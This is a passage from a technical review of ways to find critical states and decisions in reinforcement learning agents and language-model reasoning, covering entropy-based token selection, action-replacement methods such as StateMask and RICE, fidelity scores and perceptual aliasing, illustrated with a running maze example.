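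CARL begins with one or more complete runs of a task. It then repeatedly picks the state with the fewest sampled actions relative to its entropy, draws a new action there and lets the agent finish the task. The runs form a tree. CARL estimates the value of each state by averaging the values of the states that follow it, and credits each action with the change in value it produces. It updates the model using only the actions taken from states where the tree branches.

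The largest saving was for a 4-billion-parameter model that could take up to 32 actions per question. CARL updated it on an average of 32.0 actions per question, compared with 115.2 for GRPO, a reduction of 72%. The average answer score also rose from 57.4 to 59.2. CARL saved almost nothing on a 3-billion-parameter model, with 32.0 actions compared with 32.9, because that model's runs were short.

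The 72% figure overstates the saving in computation. In the same test, CARL generated more actions per question than GRPO (141.3 against 115.2). When the limit was ten actions, training took 404 GPU-hours with CARL and 423 with GRPO. A lighter version of CARL that started from one complete run instead of eight took 253 GPU-hours and still scored slightly higher than GRPO (57.6 against 57.0).

Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time, using the ten-action limit. The full version scored 58.4. Updating on all actions lowered this to 57.5, and branching at random states instead of uncertain ones lowered it to 56.2, which is worse than ordinary GRPO. The largest drop, to 52.9, came from crediting actions with the final reward instead of the change in value. So entropy helped choose where to branch, but comparing alternative actions mattered more. The significance tests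 repeated the evaluation of the trained models but not the training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

According to the paper, CARL will do worse than GRPO where the model is confidently wrong, because CARL won't explore the alternatives. The paper's example of a difficult question, naming the spouse of the singer Rosanne Cash, shows why this matters. The GRPO-trained agent found that she had married Rodney Crowell in 1979 and gave his name. The CARL-trained agent searched again and found that she had married John Leventhal in 1995.

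The critical decision was whether to answer or keep searching. If an agent always answers at that point, its entropy and measured criticality will both be low, even though another search would have corrected the result.

### Forking tokens

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the individual tokens in a language model's reasoning. It measures the entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, while the top 20% were above 0.672. At an entropy of 0.672, the choice of token is about as uncertain as the choice of doors at A.

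Tokens with high average entropy included "however", "since" and "suppose", which often introduce a new line of reasoning. Low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens*.

They first tested the idea without any training, by changing how randomly the model chose its tokens. Making the forking tokens less random hurt accuracy much more than doing the same to the other tokens. Making the other tokens more random could reduce the output to nonsense, while making the forking tokens more random did much less harm.

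They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics problems with a variant of GRPO, using either all the tokens or only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and then for AIME 2025 alone.

| Model size (parameters) | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
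|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| 14 billion | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| 32 billion | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training on the top 10% or 50% of tokens by entropy, instead of the top 20%, made little difference to the smallest model. For the two larger models, 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and using all tokens was clearly worse. Training the smallest model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy greatly reduced its accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on the top 10% or 20% also did better on a programming benchmark, although the training problems were mostly mathematical.

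Ignoring most of the tokens does so little harm because, under the gradient formula, near-certain tokens contribute very little of the expected signal. If the entropy is below 0.01, the most likely token has a probability of at least about 0.999, so p(1 − p) is at most about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for an even choice between two tokens.

It is harder to explain why leaving them out *improved* the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that it encouraged exploration, since the models' overall entropy stayed higher for much of the training. The trained models also wrote longer answers, with the 14-billion-parameter model averaging 7,628 tokens instead of 4,752, so some of the gain may come from reasoning for longer.

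*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) selects a fixed share of the tokens in each response, such as the top 10%, because a fixed entropy threshold would select fewer tokens as the model became more confident. However, every response then contributes the same share of "important" tokens, even one that contains no real decisions.

In the maze, learning moves B from the top of the entropy ranking to the bottom. Language models seem to change much less. Wang and colleagues compared the 14-billion-parameter model before and after training on the same text, and more than 86% of the top 20% of positions by entropy were the same. Pretraining had already taught the model spelling, grammar and common phrases, so most of its choices were settled before reinforcement learning began. This is probably why entropy is a more useful guide for a language model than for an agent that starts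 from scratch, whose entropy is high everywhere. The positions that dropped out of the top 20% may include some decisions that training settled, which a search for high entropy in the final model would miss.

### Replications and other models

*Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on another Qwen model, with three training runs for each method and a random selection of tokens as a control. The average score on AIME 2024 was 20.0 when training on all tokens, 21.4 when training on the 20% with the highest entropy, and 16.4 when training on a random 20%. The three runs ranged from 20.0 to 22.5 with the highest-entropy tokens and from 19.4 to 20.6 with all tokens, so the advantage over full training is modest. The advantage over a random selection is much clearer.

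Oddly, training on a random 80% of tokens scored 17.4, well below training on all of them, although it should have kept most of the useful signal. Random selection may therefore be harmful in itself, which would make the high-entropy tokens look more important than they are.

Jin and colleagues then tried the method on problems with images, such as geometry diagrams. The top 20% of tokens by entropy scored 56.2 on average, slightly below the 56.5 for all tokens and barely above the 56.0 for a random 20%. To find out why, they added noise to each image and recorded which of the model's token probabilities changed most. The top 20% of tokens by entropy included only 59% of the top 20% by sensitivity to the image.

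Low-entropy tokens can matter in tasks that involve images because a model can be nearly certain about what a clear image shows. If a diagram shows that a side is 5 centimetres long, the model may write "5" with little doubt, and the rest of the solution will depend on it. When Jin and colleagues selected tokens by combining entropy with sensitivity to the image, the average over seven benchmarks was 58.8, compared with 57.1 for all tokens and 56.5 for entropy alone. Removing entropy from the combined score lowered the average by about 0.9 points, while removing either of the two measures of image sensitivity lowered it by about 2.7.

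In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) studied what reinforcement learning changes by comparing four pairs of models, each made up of an original model and a version trained further on mathematics. At every position in the original model's answers, they checked whether the trained version ranked a different token first. It did so at only about 1% to 4% of positions, where the original model's entropy was between 7 and 13 times higher than elsewhere. The new token was almost always among the original model's five most probable tokens.

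In the next experiment, the original model wrote an answer, with the trained model's token substituted wherever their choices differed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, whereas random replacements didn't help. The match was practically guaranteed, though the paper presents the result as evidence of cause and effect. Both models always chose their most likely token, so replacing every differing token produces the trained model's own answer.

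A more informative version of the test used the trained model's choice only where the original model's entropy was above 1.2. This recovered the full gain in accuracy for one pair and nearly all of it for another. For the other two pairs, accuracy improved substantially but stayed below the trained model's. Correcting every disagreement would have closed the gap, so the shortfall must come from places where training changed the model's preference even though the original model's entropy was below the threshold.

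Akgül and colleagues also built a method that trains a model only at high-entropy positions and discourages changes everywhere else. With 50 problems and a few dollars of computing, it often matched models trained with full reinforcement learning. For example, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 47.2% on six benchmarks, while two versions trained with full reinforcement learning averaged 41.0% and 48.5%.

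The evidence from other model families is limited. Wang and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B, which initially solved only about 1% of the training problems. They first had to train it on 10,000 correct solutions written by a Qwen model, so it may have learned Qwen's tendencies too. Training on only the forking tokens still worked better than training on all tokens, but accuracy was low either way, and Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing.

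Akgül and colleagues' training method raised Mistral-7B's average from 5.6% to 8.9%, while ordinary reinforcement learning had no effect. However, their comparison of individual tokens used only Qwen models, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning changes other model families in the same few places.

Some researchers prefer to keep the low-entropy tokens in training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that ignoring all of them may make training unstable, and instead limits how far their probabilities can move. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* gives them less weight without a sharp cutoff. This caution seems reasonable because the tokens share parameters, even if each low-entropy one contributes little by itself.

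### Uncertain wording and uncertain decisions

A model can also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the result. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified tokens that help to plan a solution and compared them with the 30% of tokens that had the highest entropy. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected different ways of wording or calculating the same thing, so the choice between them, like the choice between the doors at A, made no difference to the result.

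*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly things like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' list of forking tokens, but they averaged the entropy of each common word over all its uses, which would hide a word that is usually predictable but occasionally very uncertain.

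In the same paper, words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively" were among the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability. A low-probability token can occur at a low-entropy position, because entropy depends on the probabilities of all the options there, not only the one the model picked. For example, when the trained agent in the maze steps off the ledge, it takes a very improbable action in a state with very low entropy.

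*STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection for agents, that entropy may be high because a state offers many sensible actions, not because the agent is unsure. The paper groups visits to the same state across several runs and measures how far the entropy at each visit is from the state's average. In a simulated household and an online shop, entropy unusually far above or below that average tended to go with worse actions and less attention to the goal and earlier events.

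The training method applies extra rewards and penalties at those steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 92.2% of the household tasks, compared with 86.7% for the strongest alternative. The extra reward encourages the agent to use the goal and its history, so the improvement doesn't come from better measurement alone.

This adjustment removes the false alarm at A, where the agent is equally uncertain on every visit. But it can't identify the ledge either, because the agent is equally certain there every time. It is useful for finding unusual moments in an agent's behaviour, but not for ranking states by how much is at stake.

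*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that entropy wrongly flags positions where a model spreads its probability over near-equivalents such as "company" and "company's". It instead tests positions more directly, by substituting other tokens, letting the model complete the answer several times and checking whether the result changes. Such a test would quickly show that the doors at A don't matter. It could also reveal the danger at B long after the agent had stopped falling, if the substitutes included the fatal step and not just the actions the agent was already likely to take.

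## Replacing the agent's actions and measuring the loss

The most direct way to test a decision is to replace the agent's action in one situation, let the agent carry on, and measure how much return it loses. This is *action replacement*, and the substitute action is the *default action*. The method needs no value estimates or action probabilities, so it works even on an agent that the researcher can run but not inspect. It does need an environment that can run many times, usually a simulator, and the researcher has to choose the default action.

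### Borrowing a method for finding bugs

Pouget and colleagues adapted *spectrum-based fault localisation*, a technique programmers use to find the faulty line in a program. The programmer runs many tests, records which lines each test executed, and looks for lines that ran often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones.

For a policy, the tests are *mutant runs*. When the agent first reaches a state in a run, the algorithm tosses a weighted coin to decide whether the agent will follow its policy there or take the default action. The same choice applies whenever the agent returns to that state during the run. A run passes if it meets a condition set by the researcher, such as reaching the goal or scoring above a threshold, and fails otherwise. Pouget and colleagues chose the score threshold to get a reasonable mix of passes and failures.

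For every state, the algorithm counts how many runs passed and how many failed when the agent used its own action there, and how many passed and failed when it used the default action. A state's counts exclude runs that never reached it.

Suppose the agent in the example maze never makes a mistake of its own, the default is a random action and the coin is fair. In 64 typical runs, the counts would be:

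| Place | Own action, passed | Own action, failed | Default, passed | Default, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two equal doors | 18 | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| B: the ledge | 24 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| C: the junction | 24 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The counts for C add up to only 48 because the agent fell off the ledge in the other 16 runs.

A formula then turns the four counts into a score. One of the most common, called Ochiai, is

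score = (default, failed) / √(all failed × all default)

where both totals include only runs that reached the state. The score is 14/√(28 × 32) = 0.47 for A, 20/√(28 × 32) = 0.67 for B and 12/√(12 × 24) = 0.71 for C.

A correctly ranks last, but its score is well above zero even though the choice of door makes no difference, so the order of the states is more informative than the size of the scores. C also scores higher than B, although a random action halves the chance of success at either place. This happens because some runs that got past B failed later at C, and those failures weaken the evidence about B.

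Another formula, Wong-II, subtracts the passes from the failures among the runs that used the default. It gives B a score of 8 and C a score of 0, which reverses their order. Pouget and colleagues used four formulas and reported whichever did best at each point, so their method had a small advantage over the single random ranking they compared it with.

The published formulas treat the policy's own action as the suspected cause of failure, so applying them literally would rank A first and C last. The version above treats the default action as the suspected cause, which is presumably what Pouget and colleagues intended.

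In an Atari game, the agent may hardly ever see exactly the same screen twice, so Pouget and colleagues shrank each screen to 18 by 14 pixels with a few shades of grey and ranked these simplified states instead.

### How much a pruned policy can leave out

Pouget and colleagues call their simplified policies *pruned policies*. In the main experiments, the default action was to repeat the previous action. To check the ranking, they gradually restored the original decisions, starting with the top-ranked states, until the pruned policy recovered 90% of the original reward.

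They write in summary that the default can often take over in 90% of states, but only one of their 25 test environments, Breakout, recovered with 10% of the states restored. The environments were a grid world, the pole-balancing task CartPole and 23 Atari games. Fifteen others needed between 20% and 50% of the states restored, three needed more, and six Atari games never recovered. The mutant runs had missed many states, and the pruned policies used the default in all of those states, so the six failures don't show that every decision in those games matters.

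Counting steps instead of states makes the results weaker still. In Space Invaders, recovering the reward required restoring only 30% of the states, but the agent then followed the original policy for 93% of the steps. The share of steps was above 80% in 13 of the 19 environments where pruning worked. With the standard settings, it was below half only in CartPole, Krull and Pong. The share of steps is probably higher than the share of states because the list of states includes many odd situations that arise only in mutant runs, and leaving those out does not lower the reward if the pruned policy never reaches them. The experiments therefore support the idea that only a few decisions matter, but much less strongly than the 90% figure suggests.

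Pouget and colleagues also compared a good CartPole policy with a bad one. In the top 10% of states, as ranked for the good policy, the two policies chose the same action 80% of the time. They differed mostly in lower-ranked states, so an auditor who inspected only the top-ranked states might have trouble telling which policy was the bad one.

### A causal version

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, dropped the suspiciousness formulas and measured the effect of each decision directly:

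effect = expected return with the policy's action − average expected return with a random action

The agent follows its usual policy at all other steps. If the policy is optimal, the effect is the same as the best-minus-average value gap, but it comes from experiments instead of a network's estimates.

In 20 grid worlds with pools of lava, policies pruned using this ranking did about as well as those pruned using fault localisation. McNamee and Chockler acknowledge the lack of overall improvement but argue that the causal measure is more direct and easier to interpret. That seems right, since an effect of 0.5 has a plain meaning, unlike an Ochiai score of 0.67.

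The two methods are similar despite their names. Fault localisation usually finds only correlations, but here the method chooses at random when to use the default action, so the counts come from something like a randomised experiment. The main difference is that a mutant run may replace the agent's actions in several states at once.

### The result depends on the default

Both methods measure how much better the policy's action is than the default, so changing the default can change the list of critical states. Suppose the safe action at B is to go left. The table shows how much return a perfect agent in the maze loses under three defaults.

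| Default action | Loss at A | Loss at B | Loss at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 after green, 1 after purple |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1 after green, 0 after purple |

If the default is to go left, the ledge looks as harmless as the doors at A. This result correctly shows whether the agent could use a simpler rule at B, but it is badly misleading about where a mistake would be fatal.

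Pouget and colleagues mention a similar case in CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. If the default were always to push right, the agent's decisions would matter more when the pole leaned left, since pushing right would then make it fall. Their grid-world results also reflect the default. When the default is "repeat the previous action", the important states tend to be those where the agent has to turn.

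They repeated the experiments with random actions as the default, found similar or slightly worse results, and concluded that the choice of default didn't affect their conclusions. That may be true of the pruned policies' performance, but it doesn't follow that the same states would rank highest under both defaults.

The choice of replacement actions can be easy to overlook in a paper's appendix. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) uses random actions, but in its driving environment it excludes manoeuvres that would cause a collision. The test is therefore likely to miss some of the states where a crash is the main danger.

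*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) instead looks for the most damaging replacement. It trains a second policy to make small changes to the actions of an agent that learned by imitating an expert. A state is critical if some small change to the action there would make the outcome much worse. Limiting the size of the change rules out the extreme actions that distort the best-minus-worst value gap, but someone still has to choose the limit.

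### Several random actions in a row

A single random action often does little harm because the agent can correct it on the next step. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the *true criticality* of a moment as the expected loss when the agent takes n random actions in a row and then returns to its policy.

To estimate the loss, researchers save the simulator's state, let the agent continue normally, then return to the saved state many times and try different random actions. They don't need to run every game to the end, because discounting makes distant rewards count for little. With a discount factor of 0.99, looking 459 steps ahead keeps the expected error to about 1%, assuming the effects on reward are spread evenly over time.

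The result depends on n. In the maze, one random action at A causes no loss, two (at A and B) cause a loss of 0.5, and three cause a loss of 0.75. With n = 2, A looks as critical as B does with n = 1, although the choice of door still doesn't matter. True criticality measures how soon a period of bad behaviour would cause harm, which is useful to a person supervising the agent but less useful for finding the exact decision that matters.

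Repeated simulation is also too slow for live supervision. Grushin and colleagues run the simulations in advance and use them to calibrate a quick measure based on the policy's outputs. From this measure they calculate a *safety margin*, which is the number of random actions the agent can probably take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen limit.

In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, 47% of the agent's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest safety margins, over nine times as many as a random 5% would contain. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising those moments could prevent roughly half of the agent's errors. This is an upper limit, because the supervisor would also have to react in time and know what to do instead.

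### StateMask: learning where to interfere

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second neural network, the mask network, to choose where to replace the agent's actions, and leaves the original policy unchanged. At each step, the mask network takes the state as input and either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a different one picked at random. After training, the importance of a state is the probability that the mask network keeps the agent's action there.

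The mask network learns to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total return. A mask that never interfered would bring this to zero, so there is also a *sparsity constraint*, which requires the mask to replace at least a certain share of actions. In practice, the training algorithm adds a bonus for masking, multiplied by a weight w.

The absolute value makes training harder. An algorithm that raised the masked agent's return whenever it was too low and lowered it whenever it was too high might keep overshooting. StateMask is instead designed to keep each new return no further from the original agent's return than the current one is. If the original agent earns 0.8 and the masked agent 0.6, the next version should earn between 0.6 and 1.0. The practical algorithm only approximates this rule, but the difference between the two agents' returns did shrink steadily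 during training.

Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten games. Three were fairly simple (CartPole, Pendulum and Pong), three were more complex (StarCraft II and two contests between simulated humanoid robots), and four were turn-based (Connect 4, Tic-Tac-Toe, Breakthrough and the card game DouDizhu). On average, the masked agent's return differed from the original's by 5.17%. The difference ranged from 0.00% in CartPole to 14.98% in DouDizhu.

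These errors mean little unless we know how often the mask replaced the agent's actions. In five of the ten games, including CartPole, the weight w was zero, so the training objective gave no reward for replacing actions. A mask that did nothing would also have an error of 0.00%. A small error is therefore not evidence that the network learned a useful ranking in those games, though it may have.

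Some individual results are convincing. In one StarCraft II game, the mask marked the early steps, when the agent was producing units and buildings, as critical. It marked the final steps as unimportant, because the opponent's army was already beaten and the agent's units would keep attacking without further orders.

### Effects that cancel or combine

Because StateMask compares only average returns, it can miss decisions whose effects cancel out. Suppose an agent in the maze always crosses the ledge safely but turns left at C whatever colour it saw. It succeeds half the time. If the mask replaced every left turn with a right turn, the agent would fail after green and succeed after purple, so it would still succeed half the time. StateMask could therefore override every decision at C and rate C as unimportant, even though the turn decides the outcome of every run. Comparing the returns separately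 for each colour would reveal the problem.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that helpful and harmful decisions in the same run offset each other. This is serious for an audit, because an auditor needs to find policies that do well in some cases and badly in others.

Other decisions matter only in combination. Suppose either of two switches opens a door, and an agent always presses both. Replacing one press does no harm, so the causal ranking would give each an effect of zero, but replacing both would leave the agent locked in. Mutant runs would catch some of these cases because they sometimes replace both decisions. StateMask could also learn not to block both presses, but it might then block only one, making that press look irrelevant and the other critical even though the two are equivalent. McNamee and Chockler leave such combinations to future work.

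### RICE: a simpler objective with a stronger assumption

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the training of the mask. It assumes that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the policy's own. Under this assumption, masking can never raise the expected return, so the absolute value is unnecessary. The mask can maximise the masked agent's return plus a bonus α for each action it replaces. This is close to the lazy-MDP idea, except that the policy stays fixed.

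The simpler method needed 16.8% less training time on average and achieved similar fidelity scores. But the assumption is questionable for the agents RICE is meant to improve. Cheng and colleagues argue that a trained agent should do much better than a random one, which is true overall but not necessarily in every state. An agent that always stepped off the ledge at B would do better there with random actions. Replacing its action would raise the return, so the RICE mask would learn to replace it and would mark the agent's worst decision as unimportant. StateMask would learn not to replace it, because that would raise the return above the original agent's, and would mark B as critical.

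The StateMask experiments had already shown this problem. Cheng and colleagues tried an almost identical objective on partly trained or weaker agents, and it preserved their returns less well in all four games. In Breakthrough, the error was 28.57%, compared with 12.89% for StateMask. They explain that the simpler mask could win by replacing the agent's mistakes with random actions, and so miss the states responsible for its failures. For an audit, StateMask's original objective seems clearly better.

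### Predicting the return from recordings

Some methods look for critical states without replacing any actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides them into those that first learn a model and those that use the environment's own functions. A model trained on recordings needs no simulator, but it can only find patterns in what the agent already does.

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues) trains a model to predict the final reward of a recorded run. A recurrent neural network summarises each step, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process captures which steps and which runs are alike. A linear formula then combines the results into a prediction, and *EDGE* uses the formula's weight on each step as that step's importance.

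In the basic version, each step number has the same weight in every run. This makes sense if the runs all move at about the same pace, but step 40 could be crucial in one run and unimportant in another. Guo and colleagues suggest using the similarities between steps to adapt the explanation to each run, and also describe a version that calculates separate weights for each one.

In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. By then the paddle may have been too far away for any action to help. Finding the last moment when the agent could still have reached the ball requires trying other actions.

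The Deep State Identifier, the method in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, adds a second network to its return predictor, which gives each video frame an importance score. The second network has three aims in training:

- the important frames should be enough to predict the return
- there should be as few of them as possible
- the remaining frames should be useless for predicting it

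The first test was a grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The authors labelled the states they considered critical, such as those just before the agent opened a door or picked up the key. They measured how well the method matched these labels with an F1 score, which penalises both missed states and false alarms. The score was 80.3% with all three aims and 69.0% with only the first.

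The method's importance scores also depended on earlier events. States around the opening of an ordinary door had an average importance of 81 out of 100 if the agent was carrying the key, and 67 if it wasn't. But states where nothing much was happening still averaged 54, so the ranking is more informative than the scores. When trained to tell two policies apart instead of predicting the return, the method highlighted the moments when one of them led the agent into the wrong room.

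Another test interfered with the agent's actions in the 30 highest-scoring states of a Pong game. When the method had been trained on recordings of a single policy, this lowered that policy's win rate by 78 percentage points. It lowered the win rate of policies trained from other random seeds by only 31 points, while interfering in 30 random states lowered it by 63. Training the method on recordings of several policies increased the drop to 85 points. The single-policy version had apparently learned one agent's habits rather than which moments in Pong matter, so an auditor should be wary of using it on a policy it wasn't trained on.

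### The fidelity score

Guo and colleagues introduced a *fidelity score* to compare methods. It measures how much the return changes when the agent acts randomly in the states a method identifies as critical. The calculation has four steps.

1. Take the steps of a run that the method ranks highest, such as the top 10%, and find the longest unbroken sequence among them.
2. Replay the run up to the start of that sequence.
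3. Make the agent act at random for the length of the sequence, then let it finish the run normally.
4. Compare the final reward with the original.

In the form used for StateMask, where a higher score is better, the formula is

fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the sequence and L is the length of the run.

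Dividing by the length stops a method from scoring well just by selecting most of the run, but it can also favour trivial findings. Suppose that, in a run of 200 steps, one method finds a ten-step sequence that changes the reward by half the maximum. Its score is log(0.5/0.05) = 2.30. Another method finds a single step that changes the reward by a tenth of the maximum, and its score is log(0.1/0.005) = 3.00. The second method scores higher, although its finding has only a fifth of the effect on the reward.

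The score also ignores the direction of the change, so an improvement counts as much as a loss. It tests only one sequence per run, which Guo and colleagues list as a limitation. If a run contains two separate critical moments, a method gets no credit for finding both.

Grushin and colleagues object more broadly that tests like this penalise false alarms but tend to ignore missed states. The test never checks the steps that a method ranks low. Missed states matter more to an auditor, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes while a missed state can leave a dangerous fault undiscovered.

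StateMask had the highest fidelity score in all ten games and at every setting tested. But the test replaces the agent's actions with random ones, and StateMask learns from the same kind of replacement in the same environment, while EDGE has only recordings to learn from. The result shows that StateMask learned its task well, but a test that replaced actions differently might favour another method.

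One of the baselines, "Value-max", was also weaker than it looks. Cheng and colleagues credit it to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but it ranks states by state value, V(s), whereas both of those works use differences between action values. In the maze, A and B have the same state value but very different value gaps, so beating Value-max is very weak evidence of how StateMask compares with the value gap. The lazy-gap baseline is a fairer comparison, though Cheng and colleagues had to approximate the action values for several agents that had none.

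Fidelity scores from different papers aren't always comparable, because experiments can test different parts of a run. The experiments with RICE test the stretch with the highest average importance rather than the longest unbroken sequence of top-ranked steps.

A better test would replace actions at a random sample of all the states, including low-ranked ones, measure the resulting loss, and compare every method with those measurements. Grushin and colleagues' true criticality could provide the measurements, at least for random actions.

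### Retraining from critical states

Another test of a method is whether its critical states help to improve the agent. Cheng and colleagues replayed runs up to the start of the most critical sequence and continued training from there, which they call patching. With StateMask, the win rate rose by 1.87 percentage points in Pong, 2.40 in Connect 4, 2.42 in one of the robot contests and 0.47 in DouDizhu. Each gain was larger than with the other methods, but sometimes only slightly. In Connect 4, for example, EDGE's critical states raised the win rate by 2.00 points.

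Well-trained agents have little room to improve, so Cheng and colleagues also tried weaker ones. Their gains were much larger, but the choice of method mattered even less. In Breakthrough, the win rate rose by 69.0 points with StateMask, 68.8 with the lazy-gap and 65.8 with Value-max. Most of the improvement probably came from the extra training, and the comparison didn't include starting from randomly chosen states.

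The experiments with RICE did include that control. RICE starts some training runs from the most critical state of a recent run and others from the usual beginning, because starting only from critical states can make the agent too specialised. It also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table shows the final reward in six of the eight tasks; higher is better.

| Task | Before retraining | Random starting states | Critical starting states |
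|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d (simulated robot) | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Self-driving car | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

For the three robots, random starting states gave at least 85% of the improvement. In the other three tasks, starting from critical states made a substantial difference, and in network defence the random states made the agent worse. Choosing the starting states with StateMask's original mask gave almost the same results as using the simpler mask. These results are the best evidence here that action replacement finds states that are useful for something other than a replacement test, although the benefit depends on the task.

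Cheng and colleagues point out that a state can be critical even if the agent has already learned the best action there, as it has on the ledge at B. They suggest filtering out such states by checking whether the policy has stopped changing or whether its value estimates still contain large errors. That would save training time, but an auditor should keep the ledge on the list because the agent might behave differently there after further training or in a slightly different environment.

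## Aliased states: situations the agent cannot tell apart

Value gaps, policy entropy and action replacement all compare the actions available in one situation. The comparison can be badly wrong if the agent treats several situations as one. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) named this problem *perceptual aliasing* in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. Chrisman's definition, in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (1992), adds that the situations must call for different responses. Chrisman gives the example of a robot that can only see forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, which its sensors can't detect.

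An agent may also fail to tell two situations apart when its sensors supply the information to do so. Its neural network may represent them almost identically, or the agent may ignore the difference because its own habits make a shortcut reliable. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the second case *policy confounding*. A second camera would help the robot, but not an agent that already ignores the information it has.

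### What aliasing does to the value gap

The trained agent in the example maze remembers the signal. Suppose we take away its memory, so that at C it sees only a junction. Half of its visits follow a green signal and half follow a purple one, so each turn succeeds half the time and both actions are worth 0.5. The measured value gap at C is 0, although the gap is 1 in each of the two underlying states. Crossing the ledge at B is now worth 0.5 instead of 1, so the gap there falls from 1 to 0.5.

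A search for large value gaps would report only B, but the agent can already cross the ledge safely. It fails half the time because of C, which looks as unimportant as the two doors at A. Action replacement also misses C, since a random turn does no worse than the agent's own. Training can't fix this either, because updates after green push the agent toward turning left, updates after purple push it toward turning right, and on average they cancel.

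The trouble comes from averaging too early. If we save the simulator's state on a single visit to C and try both turns from there, one is worth 1 and the other 0. Averaging the gaps from many such visits gives 1, while averaging the action values first gives 0. The same idea gives a measure of how much the agent loses by not knowing where it is:

loss from aliasing = average of max Q(s, a) − max of average Q(s, a)

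Both averages are over the states that look alike. At C the loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is half of the return. At B the agent can't tell a green run from a purple one either, but the loss is 0 because the safe action is best in both.

Aliasing can also lead a learning algorithm to a worse policy than the best one possible with the agent's sensors. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 1999) describes an agent that starts in a red or a green state and may then enter one of two blue states that look identical to it. Going left earns a reward of 3 in one blue state and, judging by the averages in the paper, −4 in the other. Going right earns 1 in both.

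Q-learning, a standard method for estimating action values, averages these to −0.5 for left and 1 for right. The agent therefore heads for a blue state from either start, goes right, and earns 1.0. The best policy that uses only the current colour earns 1.875 on average. It goes left in blue and avoids the bad blue state by taking a different action in green. An agent that could tell the blue states apart would earn 2.0, so most of Q-learning's loss comes from how it handles the missing information rather than from lacking it. With an evolutionary algorithm, which scores whole policies instead of single actions, about 80% of the population consistently reached the 1.875 policy.

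### Damage at an earlier decision

Merging situations can be harmful even when the same action is best in all of them. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) give an example in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, adapted from a standard problem called Tiger. The agent stands outside one of two labelled doors, with treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. It can enter the room or swap to the other door. Once inside, it stays there forever in complete darkness and earns 1 at every step if it is with the treasure, or 0 if it is with the tiger.

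The agent remembers only its latest observation. This is enough to act optimally, because it can read the labels and its actions in the dark make no difference. Its value estimates can still be wrong. Many algorithms estimate values one step at a time, by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next observation. The agent observes darkness behind either door, so both doors get the same estimate. The table gives the values for an agent that always enters, with a discount factor of 0.9.

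| Observation | True value | One-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure door | 9 | 4.5 |
| Tiger door | 0 | 4.5 |
| Darkness | 5 | 5 |

Lambrechts and colleagues call the distance between the true values and the estimates the *aliasing bias*. It can reverse the value gap. At the tiger door, swapping is worth 8.1 more than entering, but the one-step estimates put entering ahead by 0.45. The estimate at the door is wrong because situations inside the rooms are merged, even though no choice matters in the rooms and the agent can see everything it needs at the door.

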